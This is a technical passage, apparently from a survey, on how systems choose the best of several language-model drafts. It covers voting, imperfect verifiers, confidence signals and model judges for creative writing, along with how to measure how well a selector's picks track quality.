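where u measures how similar two drafts are. If u is 1 for drafts with the same final answer and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary majority voting. With a gradual measure such as word overlap, it picks the draft most like the rest of the pool.

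The draft with the highest total similarity to the others can be an unwanted compromise. Suppose five drafts take one approach and four take another. Similarity is 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. A tenth draft mixes both approaches and has a similarity of 0.5 to every other draft. Its total is 4.5, compared with 4.1 for a member of the larger group, so the mixed draft is chosen.

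*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) avoids this by separating the groups first. It measures the overlap between two drafts in single words, word pairs and word triples. It treats the drafts as points in a network, splits the network where the connections are weakest, and keeps the larger part. It repeats this until no clear split remains, then picks the draft with the strongest connections to the others in its group. In the example, it would pick one of the five.

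Choosing among sixteen drafts from Llama models by word overlap raised accuracy from 38.8% for an average draft to 49.3% on maths, and from 18.3% to 32.3% on programming. A reward model reached 63.0% on the same maths problems. The main comparison leaves out ordinary voting on the maths answers, so it can't show whether word overlap adds anything where a simple count is possible.

Similarity in wording is only loosely related to correctness. Two programs that differ in one comparison sign look almost identical, though only one may work. Like any vote, these methods favor a mistake that most drafts share over a correct answer that appears in only a few.

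### Checks that make mistakes

A check can find a correct draft even when no other draft reaches the same answer. If the check never makes mistakes, as with a formal proof checker, every problem with at least one correct draft gets solved. Most checks sometimes accept wrong drafts, which limits accuracy no matter how many drafts are generated.

Suppose a check accepts 90% of right drafts and 5% of wrong ones. The chance that an accepted draft is right is

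0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p))

At p = 10%, the check accepts, out of every 100 drafts, an average of 9 right ones and 4.5 wrong ones, so an accepted draft is right 67% of the time. At p = 1%, the averages are 0.9 and 4.95, so an accepted draft is right only 15% of the time. The table shows how the results at p = 1% change as the pool grows.

| Drafts | Pool contains a right draft | Check accepts at least one | Accepted draft is right |
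|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 62% | 15% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.8% | 15% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 15% |

Drawing more drafts makes it more likely that the check accepts at least one. If the system returns a random accepted draft, though, that draft is no more likely to be right than it would be with fewer drafts. A vote among the accepted drafts improves as the pool grows if the right drafts share a final answer and the wrong ones do not.

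Rejecting more wrong drafts helps more than accepting more right ones. When 1% of drafts are right (p = 1%), accepting every right draft would raise the share of accepted drafts that are right from 15% to only 17%, while accepting half as many wrong drafts would raise it to 27%. Requiring every draft to pass a second check with the same error rates would raise it to 77%, if the two checks make their mistakes independently.

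Stroebl and colleagues applied this argument to code in 2024. A wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and generating more programs does not make the tests more complete. The risk of choosing a wrong program is greatest when a weak model makes many attempts at a hard problem, because p is then small and most of the programs that pass may be wrong.

Tests can also reject correct programs. CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, includes correct solutions. Brown and colleagues ran these solutions through the tests, and on 35 of 122 problems, at least one of them failed. Some tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several, and others used inputs that the problem ruled out. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the issues had tests that could pass or fail the same program on different runs. With 250 attempts at an issue, there are many chances for a flawed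 program to pass by luck, though leaving out the issues with unreliable tests hardly changed the paper's results.

### Is checking easier than solving?

When no test exists, a language model can check the drafts. This is promising if a model can recognize a correct solution more easily than it can write one.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 29 verifiers with human experts' grades on 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which required proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. The experts spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps, and they counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake.

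Weak verifiers accepted nearly everything, which is the most harmful way to fail. The published scores for Llama 3.3 70B imply that it accepted about 98% of the fully right solutions but also about 84% of the flawed ones. At those rates, if 10% of all solutions were right, an accepted solution would be right about 11% of the time, so the check would be nearly worthless.

GPT-5 was the best verifier. Its scores imply that it judged right and wrong solutions at two different accuracies, about 94% and 86%, but the scores don't show which accuracy applies to which group. If 10% of solutions are right (p = 10%), a solution it accepts would be right between 42% and 60% of the time. All 29 verifiers date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may well do better.

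Pandit and colleagues compared checking with solving by having the three models that wrote the solutions grade their own work. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The researchers conclude that checking tends to be easier and that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

However, this comparison is an easy test of checking. A model that accepted every step would score the same for checking as for solving, because it would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly. A higher score for checking shows that the models caught some of their own mistakes, but not that they could reliably pick out a flawless proof. Among the general-purpose language models tested, the better verifiers also tended to be better at solving hard problems, so checking may require some skill at solving.

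Letting the verifier reason longer improved its verdicts. The open model gpt-oss-20B's score for judging steps rose from 59.7 at low reasoning effort to 70.9 at high effort. Taking a majority vote among up to sixteen quick verdicts from the same model made almost no difference.

### Combining weak checks

A system can also combine many verifiers. Averaging their scores can work poorly, because poor verifiers count as much as good ones. On the four benchmarks that Saad-Falcon and colleagues used, the average of ten highly ranked reward models did worse than the best-ranked one alone.

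Their system, Weaver, gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers and estimates each one's accuracy mostly without knowing the right answers. It does this by measuring how often the verifiers agree. Suppose that half of all drafts are right and that each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong drafts. If the errors of verifiers with accuracies a and b are independent, then

agreement − disagreement = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

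Suppose three verifiers make errors independently, and A and B agree on 74% of drafts, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If each verifier is right more than half the time, their accuracies must be 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C.

Weaver solves a more general version of these equations. It first turns every score into a yes or no and discards the least useful verifiers. It uses labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how many drafts are right overall. Weaver then combines the verdicts on each draft into a probability that the draft is right, and picks the draft with the highest probability.

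The researchers used 33 open reward models and model judges. The table shows average accuracy on the four benchmarks. Every method except the single draft used 100 drafts per question.

| Method | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 68.4% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 16% |
| Best-ranked reward model | 72.7% | 18% |
| Average of ten reward models | 69.1% | 3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 82% |
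| Perfect selection | 91.9% | 100% |

Weaver also slightly outperformed single answers from o3-mini, an early 2025 reasoning model, which averaged 86.7%. The result shows that earlier experiments levelled off partly because their selectors failed, and that correct drafts can be recognized even when votes and single reward models miss them.

Weaver's equations overestimate the accuracy of verifiers that share a bias, because those verifiers agree more often. The gains shrank as the researchers added verifiers, which they attribute to shared errors on hard questions. Weaver also did poorly on competition problems from 2024, where very few drafts were right. The researchers tried fitting a separate version for each level of difficulty, but they grouped the questions by how many drafts were right, which an ordinary user would not know.

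Running dozens of large verifiers on every draft takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a small model with about 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97%. The researchers trained it on 80% of the questions in each benchmark and tested it on the rest, so a user with a different kind of task would probably have to train a new one.

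### The model's own confidence

The writing model's confidence can help or hurt when choosing a draft, depending on how one measures it. In Choi and Li's programming test with a Llama model, drafts were right 18.3% of the time on average. Picking the draft with the most probable wording out of sixteen raised this to 33.5%, but the draft picked by self-certainty, another confidence measure, was right only 4.3% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that a confidence score will help without testing it on the task.

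The model's internal state may contain more information than its output probabilities. In SCATR, Shyamal and colleagues train a small network to predict whether a draft is right, based on the numbers that the model's second-to-last layer produces at the end of the draft. They train it on sixteen drafts for each of as few as 164 problems with known results. The network then scores new drafts, and SCATR picks the one with the highest score.

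The researchers trained SCATR's network on one set of problems and tested it on another from the same field. Its picks were correct more often than those of the best simple confidence measure, by up to 9.1 percentage points in maths and 6.1 in programming. On one programming benchmark, SCATR picked a correct program from gpt-oss-20B's drafts 86.8% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. SCATR took 0.2 milliseconds to score a draft, and the reward model took 137.

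Some of the maths comparisons are largely inconclusive. On one set of competition problems, SCATR solved 18.5%, give or take 4.5 points, compared with 17.8% for the process reward model. For smaller models, accuracy on some maths tasks stopped improving or fell as the number of drafts grew. SCATR also needs a separate network for each writing model, and it works only if the developer can read that model's internal state, which commercial services usually don't allow.

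### Checking only what could change the choice

Sometimes no one can check a whole answer, but parts of it are easy to check. A description of a medical scan, for example, might make separate claims about the organ, the side of the body and the finding. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a limited number of checks on such claims to choose among drafts.

Their method lists the claims that appear in the pool and records whether each draft asserts, denies or ignores them. One check can then raise some drafts' scores and lower others'. Before each check, the method estimates how much the result would improve the final choice:

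value of a check = expected score of the best draft after the check − score of the best draft now

It divides this value by the resources the check requires and runs the check with the highest ratio. If it has no resources for checks, it returns the majority answer.

Suppose the two leading drafts both report pneumonia, but one places it in the left lung (55% likely to be correct) and the other in the right (45%). Confirming the pneumonia would not help to choose between them, so that check has no value. If a check of which lung is affected is correct 80% of the time, it would raise the chance of picking the correct draft from 55% to 80%, so its value is 0.25.

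Checking claims that many drafts share can take much less work than checking whole drafts. If sixteen drafts cover every combination of four yes-or-no claims, four error-free checks of those claims identify the right draft, while checking whole drafts one at a time can take fifteen checks. Zhang and colleagues stress that real pools of drafts may not be structured this neatly.

They tested the method on four sets of medical image questions. One vision-language model wrote sixteen answers to each question, and a larger one ran the checks. When the checks were reliable and distinguished between the leading answers, they corrected some wrong majority answers, but they did not help everywhere. Depending on the set, the sixteen answers included a right one for between 61.5% and 82.1% of the questions, so even perfect checks could not have solved the remaining 18% to 38%.

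## Choosing among stories, essays and other prose

Unlike a program that can be tested, a short story has no final answer that a selector could check or count. Its quality also has several parts, which readers can weigh differently. Suppose one draft scores 9 out of 10 for plot and 5 for style, while another scores 6 and 8. A reader who gives plot 70% of the weight prefers the first draft, by 7.8 to 6.6. A reader who gives style 70% prefers the second, by 7.4 to 6.2. Neither reader is mistaken, so a more careful judge could not settle which draft is better.

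### Neither the most typical draft nor the strangest

Methods based on agreement among drafts work badly for prose, because the idea that most drafts share may be the dullest. In a sample of sixteen of the time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, for example, about thirteen would compare time to a river, and a method that picks the draft most like the others would nearly always choose one of them.

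Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, found a hint of the same pattern in a collection of model-written texts. The English texts that annotators rated lower varied much less in length (a standard deviation of 593 words) than the ones they rated higher (1,802 words). The researchers take this as a sign that mediocre writing converges on formulas, although length is only a crude measure of how formulaic a text is.

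Picking the most unusual draft is no safer. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested n-gram novelty, a common measure of originality that is high when a text's word sequences are rare in a huge collection of other text. Twenty-six professional writers closely read passages of fiction, half from the *New Yorker* and half written by two open models, and judged individual phrases. A phrase counted as creative if a writer found it original, meaningful on its own and suited to its context.

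Writers were more likely to judge a phrase creative if its wording was rarer, but in about 91% of judgments on the rarest quarter of phrases, they did not find the phrase creative. Rarer phrases also fitted their context less well in the open models' passages, but not in the human passages. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5 described blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The wording is very rare, but it did not work in its context. One writer praised a human author's much plainer "Even when you're here, you're not here".

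### Learning from readers' votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of stories by their reader votes on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where people post stories in reply to a shared prompt. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers used a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later. Both stories needed at least 10 votes, and the lead had to be at least a quarter of the winner's votes. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

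The filtering improved the reward models even though it discarded most of the data. A small model trained without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy. One trained with that rule but without the length correction reached 70% but was strongly biased toward longer stories. The same model did better when trained on the 43,827 fully filtered pairs than on either larger collection.

On 2,480 newer pairs, the best trained reward models agreed with the votes 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge, reached 73%, and the smallest open models reached 58% to 60%. Training a model to write out its reasoning before the verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%.

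People wrote all the stories in those pairs. To test the reward model on generated stories, the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Forty-six online workers then judged the pairs, with at least ten workers per pair. They chose the story the reward model had picked as best 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs.

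This margin is small for such an extreme contrast. If scores are roughly normal, the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 stories lie 4.7 standard deviations apart, with the average story halfway between them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's top pick would then beat an average story only about 54% of the time.

Several differences could explain the drop from 78%. The Reddit stories came from many authors and differed clearly in votes, while stories that two related models write for the same prompt are probably closer in quality. A vote total also combines many readers' opinions, whereas each worker gave only one. The reward model was also trained only on human writing.

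Votes also reflect a particular audience. When Fein, Russo and colleagues read 50 pairs, they found the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline, while many of the losers felt dry or confusing. They note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

### When neither text has obvious faults

Ying and colleagues tested whether selectors can pick the better of two competent texts. Twenty models each wrote five responses to prompts for everything from poems to product manuals. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses because they had serious language errors or factual inconsistencies, or ignored the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. In each pair, at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, and the scores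 differed by at least one point.

The researchers also screened out pairs with large differences in length, but this control was loose. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. A selector that favours length could therefore still have some advantage.

On average, fourteen model judges chose the preferred text 53.9% of the time and seven reward models chose it 58.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, did best, with 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Ordinary reward models averaged 52.7%.

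Ying and colleagues conclude that judging style may require explicit reasoning, but they compare the average for ordinary reward models with the best generative reward model. The three generative models averaged about 65% across both languages, and one scored 50.3% in Chinese. Judges that reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3, had no consistent advantage, and reasoning lowered accuracy in *LitBench*. The average for ordinary reward models is also uncertain, because the published English scores for two of the four are identical in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

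Accuracy varied greatly by genre. In English, o3 chose the preferred poem 18 of 25 times (72.0%) but the preferred script only 5 of 23 times (21.7%). Both samples are small, so neither percentage is precise. But thirteen of the fourteen judges scored below 50% on English scripts, so bad luck is unlikely to explain o3's low score on them.

Different instructions may explain part of this. Annotators had guidelines for each genre, which for scripts included looking for stage directions and sound effects. The judges had only a general instruction to consider creativity, style and emotional effect. Anyone who used one of these judges to choose a script would often have ended up with the draft that annotators liked less.

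### Newer judges and longer texts

Later models have done only slightly better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge set-ups on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, as part of a larger benchmark, LongJudgeBench, and found an average accuracy of 57.8%. The open model Qwen3-32B did best, with 63.9% in its reasoning mode, while GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures may understate what current judges can do.

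Giving the judges a rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 57.2% but barely changed the average accuracy. On one set of research reports, by contrast, a rubric raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8%. This may be because a developer can list in advance what a good report should cover, but not what makes a story moving.

Judges of long reports can also mistake breadth for substance. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, but only a few sentences addressed the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

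When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the two creative texts, Kimi-K2.6 contradicted itself in 10.6% of pairs, GPT-5.2 in 46.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 62.0%, which is more than random error alone can explain. Order affected some of these judges far more than the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested on other material, which showed little position bias.

For some judges, presenting each pair in both orders shows which verdicts are more reliable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 58.4% accurate across both orders. A pair with contradictory verdicts counts as half right, so the judge must have been right on about 72% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same. The same calculation gives only 55% for GPT-5.2, so its consistent verdicts were hardly more reliable than the rest.

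### A selection test with professional writers

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, tested selection itself rather than accuracy on ready-made pairs. They trained a small reward model on 1,000 paragraphs that language models had written and professional writers had then edited. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The test had four steps:

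1. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy.
2. Versions of the same models, trained on the professional edits, found weak phrases in each draft and rewrote them. They produced 20 different edited versions of every draft.
3. The reward model scored the edits, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the first draft.
4. Nine professional writers ranked three versions by overall quality: the first draft, a random edit from those that remained, and the edit with the highest score. Three writers ranked each set.

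| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring edit | 1.58 |
| Random edit | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

An average rank of 1.58 means the chosen edit beat another version about 70% of the time. Most of the improvement came from selection, since a random edit ranked 0.17 places above the first draft, while the chosen edit ranked 0.51 places above a random edit.

The test may understate the benefit of selection, because the random edit had already passed the filter in the third step. All 20 edits kept most of the first draft's content, so the experiment shows that the reward model can find better wording, but not that it could choose the best of 20 different stories. The writers also came from American master's programmes in creative writing, much like the people whose edits trained the reward model, and other readers might have ranked the versions differently.

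The choice was more reliable when the two scores were further apart. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring version 66% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time when the scores differed by 0.5 points or less. This rose to 72.2% for differences above 1 point and 80% for differences above 3 points. Each edit by a professional raised the median score by about 0.2 points, so a difference of 0.5 is about the gain from two or three edits.

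The chosen edit had the best average rank in all three genres and for both writing models. Its lead was largest for fiction and for GPT-4o's drafts, probably because most of the training examples were fiction and none came from Llama. In one example from the paper, the chosen edit was about a third shorter than the first draft and scored 6.84 to the draft's 3.30, so the reward model's scores may partly reflect cutting.

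Selecting among drafts cannot supply ideas that all of them lack. A retrained version of the reward model gave paragraphs written from prompts of about 30 words median scores of 4.8 to 6.6, depending on the model that wrote them. When the prompt detailed the content in 150 to 200 words, the newest models reached about 7.0. Students' paragraphs based on the same detailed content had a median of 8.6. The researchers had trained this version to give published human writing high scores, so the gap between models and people is less informative than the improvement from a fuller prompt.

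### Experts against crowds

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested their reward model and several other selectors on existing pairs of texts. For four of their five sets, the table shows how often each selector chose the text labelled better.

| Selector | Author's original or model's imitation | Edited or unedited model text | Author's original or student's imitation | Crowd votes from Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
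| Writing reward model | 99.8% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 67.7% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 100.0% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 48.4% |

GPT-4o preferred the model's imitation to the acclaimed author's original 92.5% of the time. The reward model scored nearly perfectly on the same set, but Pangram scored 100% just by recognizing machine-written text, so a high score there doesn't require judging the quality of the writing. The second column is more relevant to choosing among a model's drafts, because expert writers ranked those texts.

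The last column suggests that experts and crowds prefer different writing. The reward model trained on expert edits did no better than chance at predicting crowd votes. o3 and GPT-4o predicted those votes better than they predicted experts' choices between edited and unedited texts. But no selector predicted more than 60% of the crowd votes correctly, so much of the disagreement may come from noise in the votes.

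Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 mark original phrases and phrases that did not fit their context, then checked whether the number of each per word predicted which of two passages people preferred. Experts tended to prefer passages with more original phrases, and so did crowds, but less strongly. Crowds also tended to reject passages with more phrases that did not fit, but experts showed no such tendency.

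The researchers suggest that experts and crowds may disagree about which phrases fit. However, GPT-5 was poor at finding misfitting phrases, and the experts compared students' writing with a model's, while the crowd compared writing from two models. The difference between the two estimates for misfitting phrases is also smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Preferences also differ among professionals in the same field. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 people who work in marketing and advertising compared 11,012 pairs of short insights and campaign ideas from sixteen models. The highest-rated model would beat the lowest-rated one only about 61% of the time. Respondents in the United States favoured o3, which ranked lower in Australia and the United Kingdom.

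Bhat and colleagues also ranked the models using three set-ups with model judges, and these rankings correlated weakly and inconsistently with the professionals' ranking. This is a reason not to replace the professionals with a judge. It is weaker evidence of how well a judge would choose among drafts, because the models were so close in quality that even a good judge might have ranked them differently.

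### Whose preference should a selector follow?

Suppose each reader's rating of a draft combines a taste that all readers share with a personal one, and two readers' ratings have a correlation of 0.25. The shared taste then accounts for a quarter of the variation in ratings, so its correlation with any one reader's ratings is √0.25, or 0.5. The expected maximum of sixteen draws from a normal distribution is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying 1.77 by each correlation gives a reader's expected gain from best-of-16, which is about 0.4 standard deviations if another reader chooses the draft and 0.9 if the choice is based on the shared taste alone.

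| Taste that the selector follows | Correlation with the reader's ratings | Reader's gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One other reader's | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| The average of many readers | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| The reader's own | 1.00 | 1.77 |

In this example, following the average gives a reader twice the gain of following one other person, but only half the gain of a perfect personal selector. The correlation of 0.25 is invented, and a personal selector would add less if readers agreed more.

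Experts are most useful when a draft has to meet a professional standard, such as a story for a literary magazine, or when ordinary readers may miss its faults. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, for example, crowd workers overlooked factual errors. A selector can also learn a lot from a small amount of expert data, as the reward model of Chakrabarty and colleagues did from only 1,000 edited paragraphs. But writers from similar writing programmes may share a preference for restrained prose that fans of an ornate fantasy novel don't have.

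General readers' votes are a sensible guide for choosing text meant for the public. They are plentiful, and averaging them removes much of the influence of any one person's taste. The average can still be a poor guide for a niche audience, and it depends on who votes. A selector trained on Reddit votes, for example, may favour a punchline where a quiet ending would suit the story better.

For a wedding speech or a chapter of the user's own novel, the choice should usually follow the user's preference, because the text has to sound right to that person. Bhat and colleagues similarly advise teams choosing between language models to test the models with the people who will use them. In the simple model, a personal selector beats the average of many readers only if its scores have a correlation above 0.5 with the user's own ratings, and a handful of the user's past choices may not be enough to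 learn their taste that well.

The user can also make the final choice. A reward model trained on expert judgments could remove the clearly weaker drafts and leave the user a few with similar scores. In the test with professional writers, the higher-scoring of two versions with similar scores won only 55% of the time, so by the experts' standard the user would lose little by choosing the other one.

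## How well the picks track quality

Developers usually check a model judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over many prompts. This can overstate how well the judge chooses between drafts, because part of the correlation comes from predicting which prompts tend to get good answers. Those predictions don't help with best-of-n, where all the drafts answer the same prompt.

A judge's scores can correlate strongly with true quality across prompts even if it chooses at random among the drafts for each prompt. For example, Landesberg's pool has four drafts with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A harder prompt might have four drafts that are each worth 0.5 less. If a judge gives 80 to every draft for the easier prompt and 30 to every draft for the harder one, its scores correlate with true quality at 0.94 over all eight drafts. But it can't tell the drafts for either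 prompt apart, so its average pick for the easier prompt is worth 0.74 instead of 0.90, and its recovery is zero.

### A test on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg measured this gap on 5,000 prompts from Arena, with four comparable answers to each. Llama 3.3 70B wrote three of them, two under the same instructions and one under different instructions, and a larger Llama model wrote the fourth. GPT-5 scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100. The data set already contained a reference score for every answer.

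| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 | not given |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 18.9% to 23.3% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% | 30.9% to 32.3% |

GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance, and missed almost four fifths of the available gain. Yet according to Landesberg, teams often treat an overall correlation of about 0.5 as good enough.

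A formula connects the two correlations:

overall r = √(B_s × B_g) × r_between + √((1 − B_s) × (1 − B_g)) × r_within

B_s is the share of the variation in the judge's scores that comes from differences between prompt averages, and B_g is the same share for the reference scores. The correlation between the two sets of prompt averages is r_between. In this experiment B_s was 74% and B_g was 81%, so r_between has a weight of 0.77 and r_within has a weight of 0.22. Agreement about prompts contributes about 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47, and agreement about drafts about 0.06.

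With the other terms fixed, the overall correlation would be 0.63 for a judge that ranked each prompt's drafts perfectly and 0.41 for one that could not rank them at all. Landesberg proves more generally that any overall correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0% to 100%.

Overall correlation can also improve when the picks do not. Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores to fit the reference scores better without changing the order of the drafts. The judges' overall correlations rose by 23% on average, while average recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

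The gap is smaller when most of the variation is among drafts for the same prompt. On 512 maths problems with 32 answers each, only 30% of the variation in correctness came from differences between problems. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

### Ties

GPT-5 gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in 67% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16%. When GPT-5's scores differed, they matched the reference on which answer was better 67.6% of the time. Counting GPT-5's ties as coin flips lowers that rate to about 55%.

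GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, but that alone doesn't explain why there were so many ties. If it had used all 20 equally often and independently, only 5% of pairs would have tied. When Landesberg simulated rounding continuous scores to 20 values, recovery fell only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Most of the ties must therefore come from GPT-5 giving the same few scores to drafts of similar quality.

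Averaging several scores for each draft breaks many of these ties. In a sample of 500 prompts, drafts tied for the top score in 99% of pools when the judge scored each draft once, and in 29% when Landesberg averaged five scores per draft. But accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points, so most of the broken ties did not lead to better picks.

Ties also make it harder to know which picks to check with a better judge, because the gap between the top two scores gives little guidance if it is nearly always zero. Landesberg simulated perfect checks on a quarter of the prompts. Choosing the prompts with the smallest gap achieved 5% of the possible improvement over choosing them at random. When the judge also gave a range for each score, choosing the prompts with the widest ranges achieved 26%.

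*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a September 2026 study of medical and scientific questions, found that a finer scale can be useful even when it makes individual verdicts less accurate. Its judges gave answers either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10 on each criterion in a list. Ratings produced fewer ties among answers to the same question in all eight settings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings agreed less closely with stronger models' verdicts, but models trained on them did better than models trained on true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons. These results come from training, where the gaps between scores matter as well as their order, so they are only indirect evidence about selection.

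### Does within-prompt correlation predict recovery?

In the normal model, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Landesberg tested five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts, and their results fit this prediction fairly well.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
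| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery was within about 6 percentage points of the prediction for every judge. GPT-5's recovery in the main experiment was also about 6 points below the prediction. Landesberg attributes that shortfall partly to ties, but Claude Sonnet 4 tied 60% of pairs and still did better than predicted, so ties alone do not explain the differences.

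The prediction fails on some other data. Within-prompt correlation was nearly the same on 300 prompts from the RewardBench 2 test set (0.63) and 300 pairs from HelpSteer2 (0.62), but recovery was 87% on RewardBench 2 and only 50% on HelpSteer2. The RewardBench 2 result is less surprising because most of its pools have one right answer and three wrong ones, which is far from a normal distribution. Within-prompt correlation is useful for comparing selectors, but measuring recovery directly is safer.

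Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of around 0.4. Under the normal model, a selector with that correlation captures about 40% of the possible gain. Whether that is enough depends on how much the drafts differ and what the extra ones cost.

### Easy comparisons inflate the results

The data set also contained a deliberately bad answer to each prompt. When Landesberg included it, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%. Both rose because the added comparisons were easy. GPT-5 ranked a good answer above the bad one 98% of the time, but it was no better than before at choosing among the four good answers.

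Even recovery can mislead, because a bad draft lowers the average score of random choice. If a draft worth 0 is added to the pool of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, random choice averages 0.59. A judge that avoids the worthless draft but picks at random among the others averages 0.74, a recovery of 49%. On the original pool, the same judge picks at random among all the drafts, so its recovery is zero. A test of a selector should therefore use the kind of drafts it will face in practice, with failed ones only as often as they really occur.

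### Mixed results for pairwise judging

Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly avoided most of the ties when Landesberg tested both methods on the same 7,000 pairs.

| Method | Ties | Recovery when choosing from two |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

GPT-5 could often pick the better of two answers even when it had given them the same score. On 3,662 pairs that it had scored equally but the reference had not, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time, and 78.5% of those choices matched the reference. The full set of 7,000 pairs includes 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, which raise these figures.

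Pairwise judging did worse in a stricter test with four drafts. The judge either scored each draft once or compared all six pairs.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from scores | Recovery from all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparing all the pairs also used more than twice as many tokens. Both samples are small. For both judges, using only four of the six comparisons gave a higher recovery than using all six, which suggests that chance played a part, since extra comparisons should normally help.

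In an exploratory analysis of the main data, pairwise judging did better than separate scoring for best-of-4, with a recovery of 51.3% against 20.7%. But almost none of the 3,741 prompts had all six pairwise comparisons of the four drafts, so the evidence for four drafts is much weaker than the evidence for two. Developers should test both methods on pools of the size they plan to use.

### How far to trust these figures

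The study has a single author and does not explain the origin of the stored reference scores that its main experiment depends on. If a language model produced them, judges that resemble that model would look better than they are. GPT-5's recovery was 21% in the main experiment but 80% in the test with 40 prompts. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so recovery probably depends heavily on the prompts and the reference scores.

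Random errors in the reference scores make a selector look worse than it is. Suppose that, among drafts for the same prompt, true quality correlates at 0.5 with a judge's scores and at 0.8 with the reference scores. If the two sets of errors are independent, the judge's scores correlate with the reference scores at only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In the normal model, the measured recovery is then 40% of the possible gain, although the true recovery is 50%. Errors that the judge and the reference share raise the measured recovery.

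The main experiment also used answers from different models or instructions, while best-of-n usually draws all the drafts from one model. Landesberg tested the usual arrangement in a pilot with only 24 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four drafts for each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was only 2.2%. A few different picks could have changed the recovery figure considerably, so the pilot shows that the problem can occur with drafts from one model, but not how severe it usually is.

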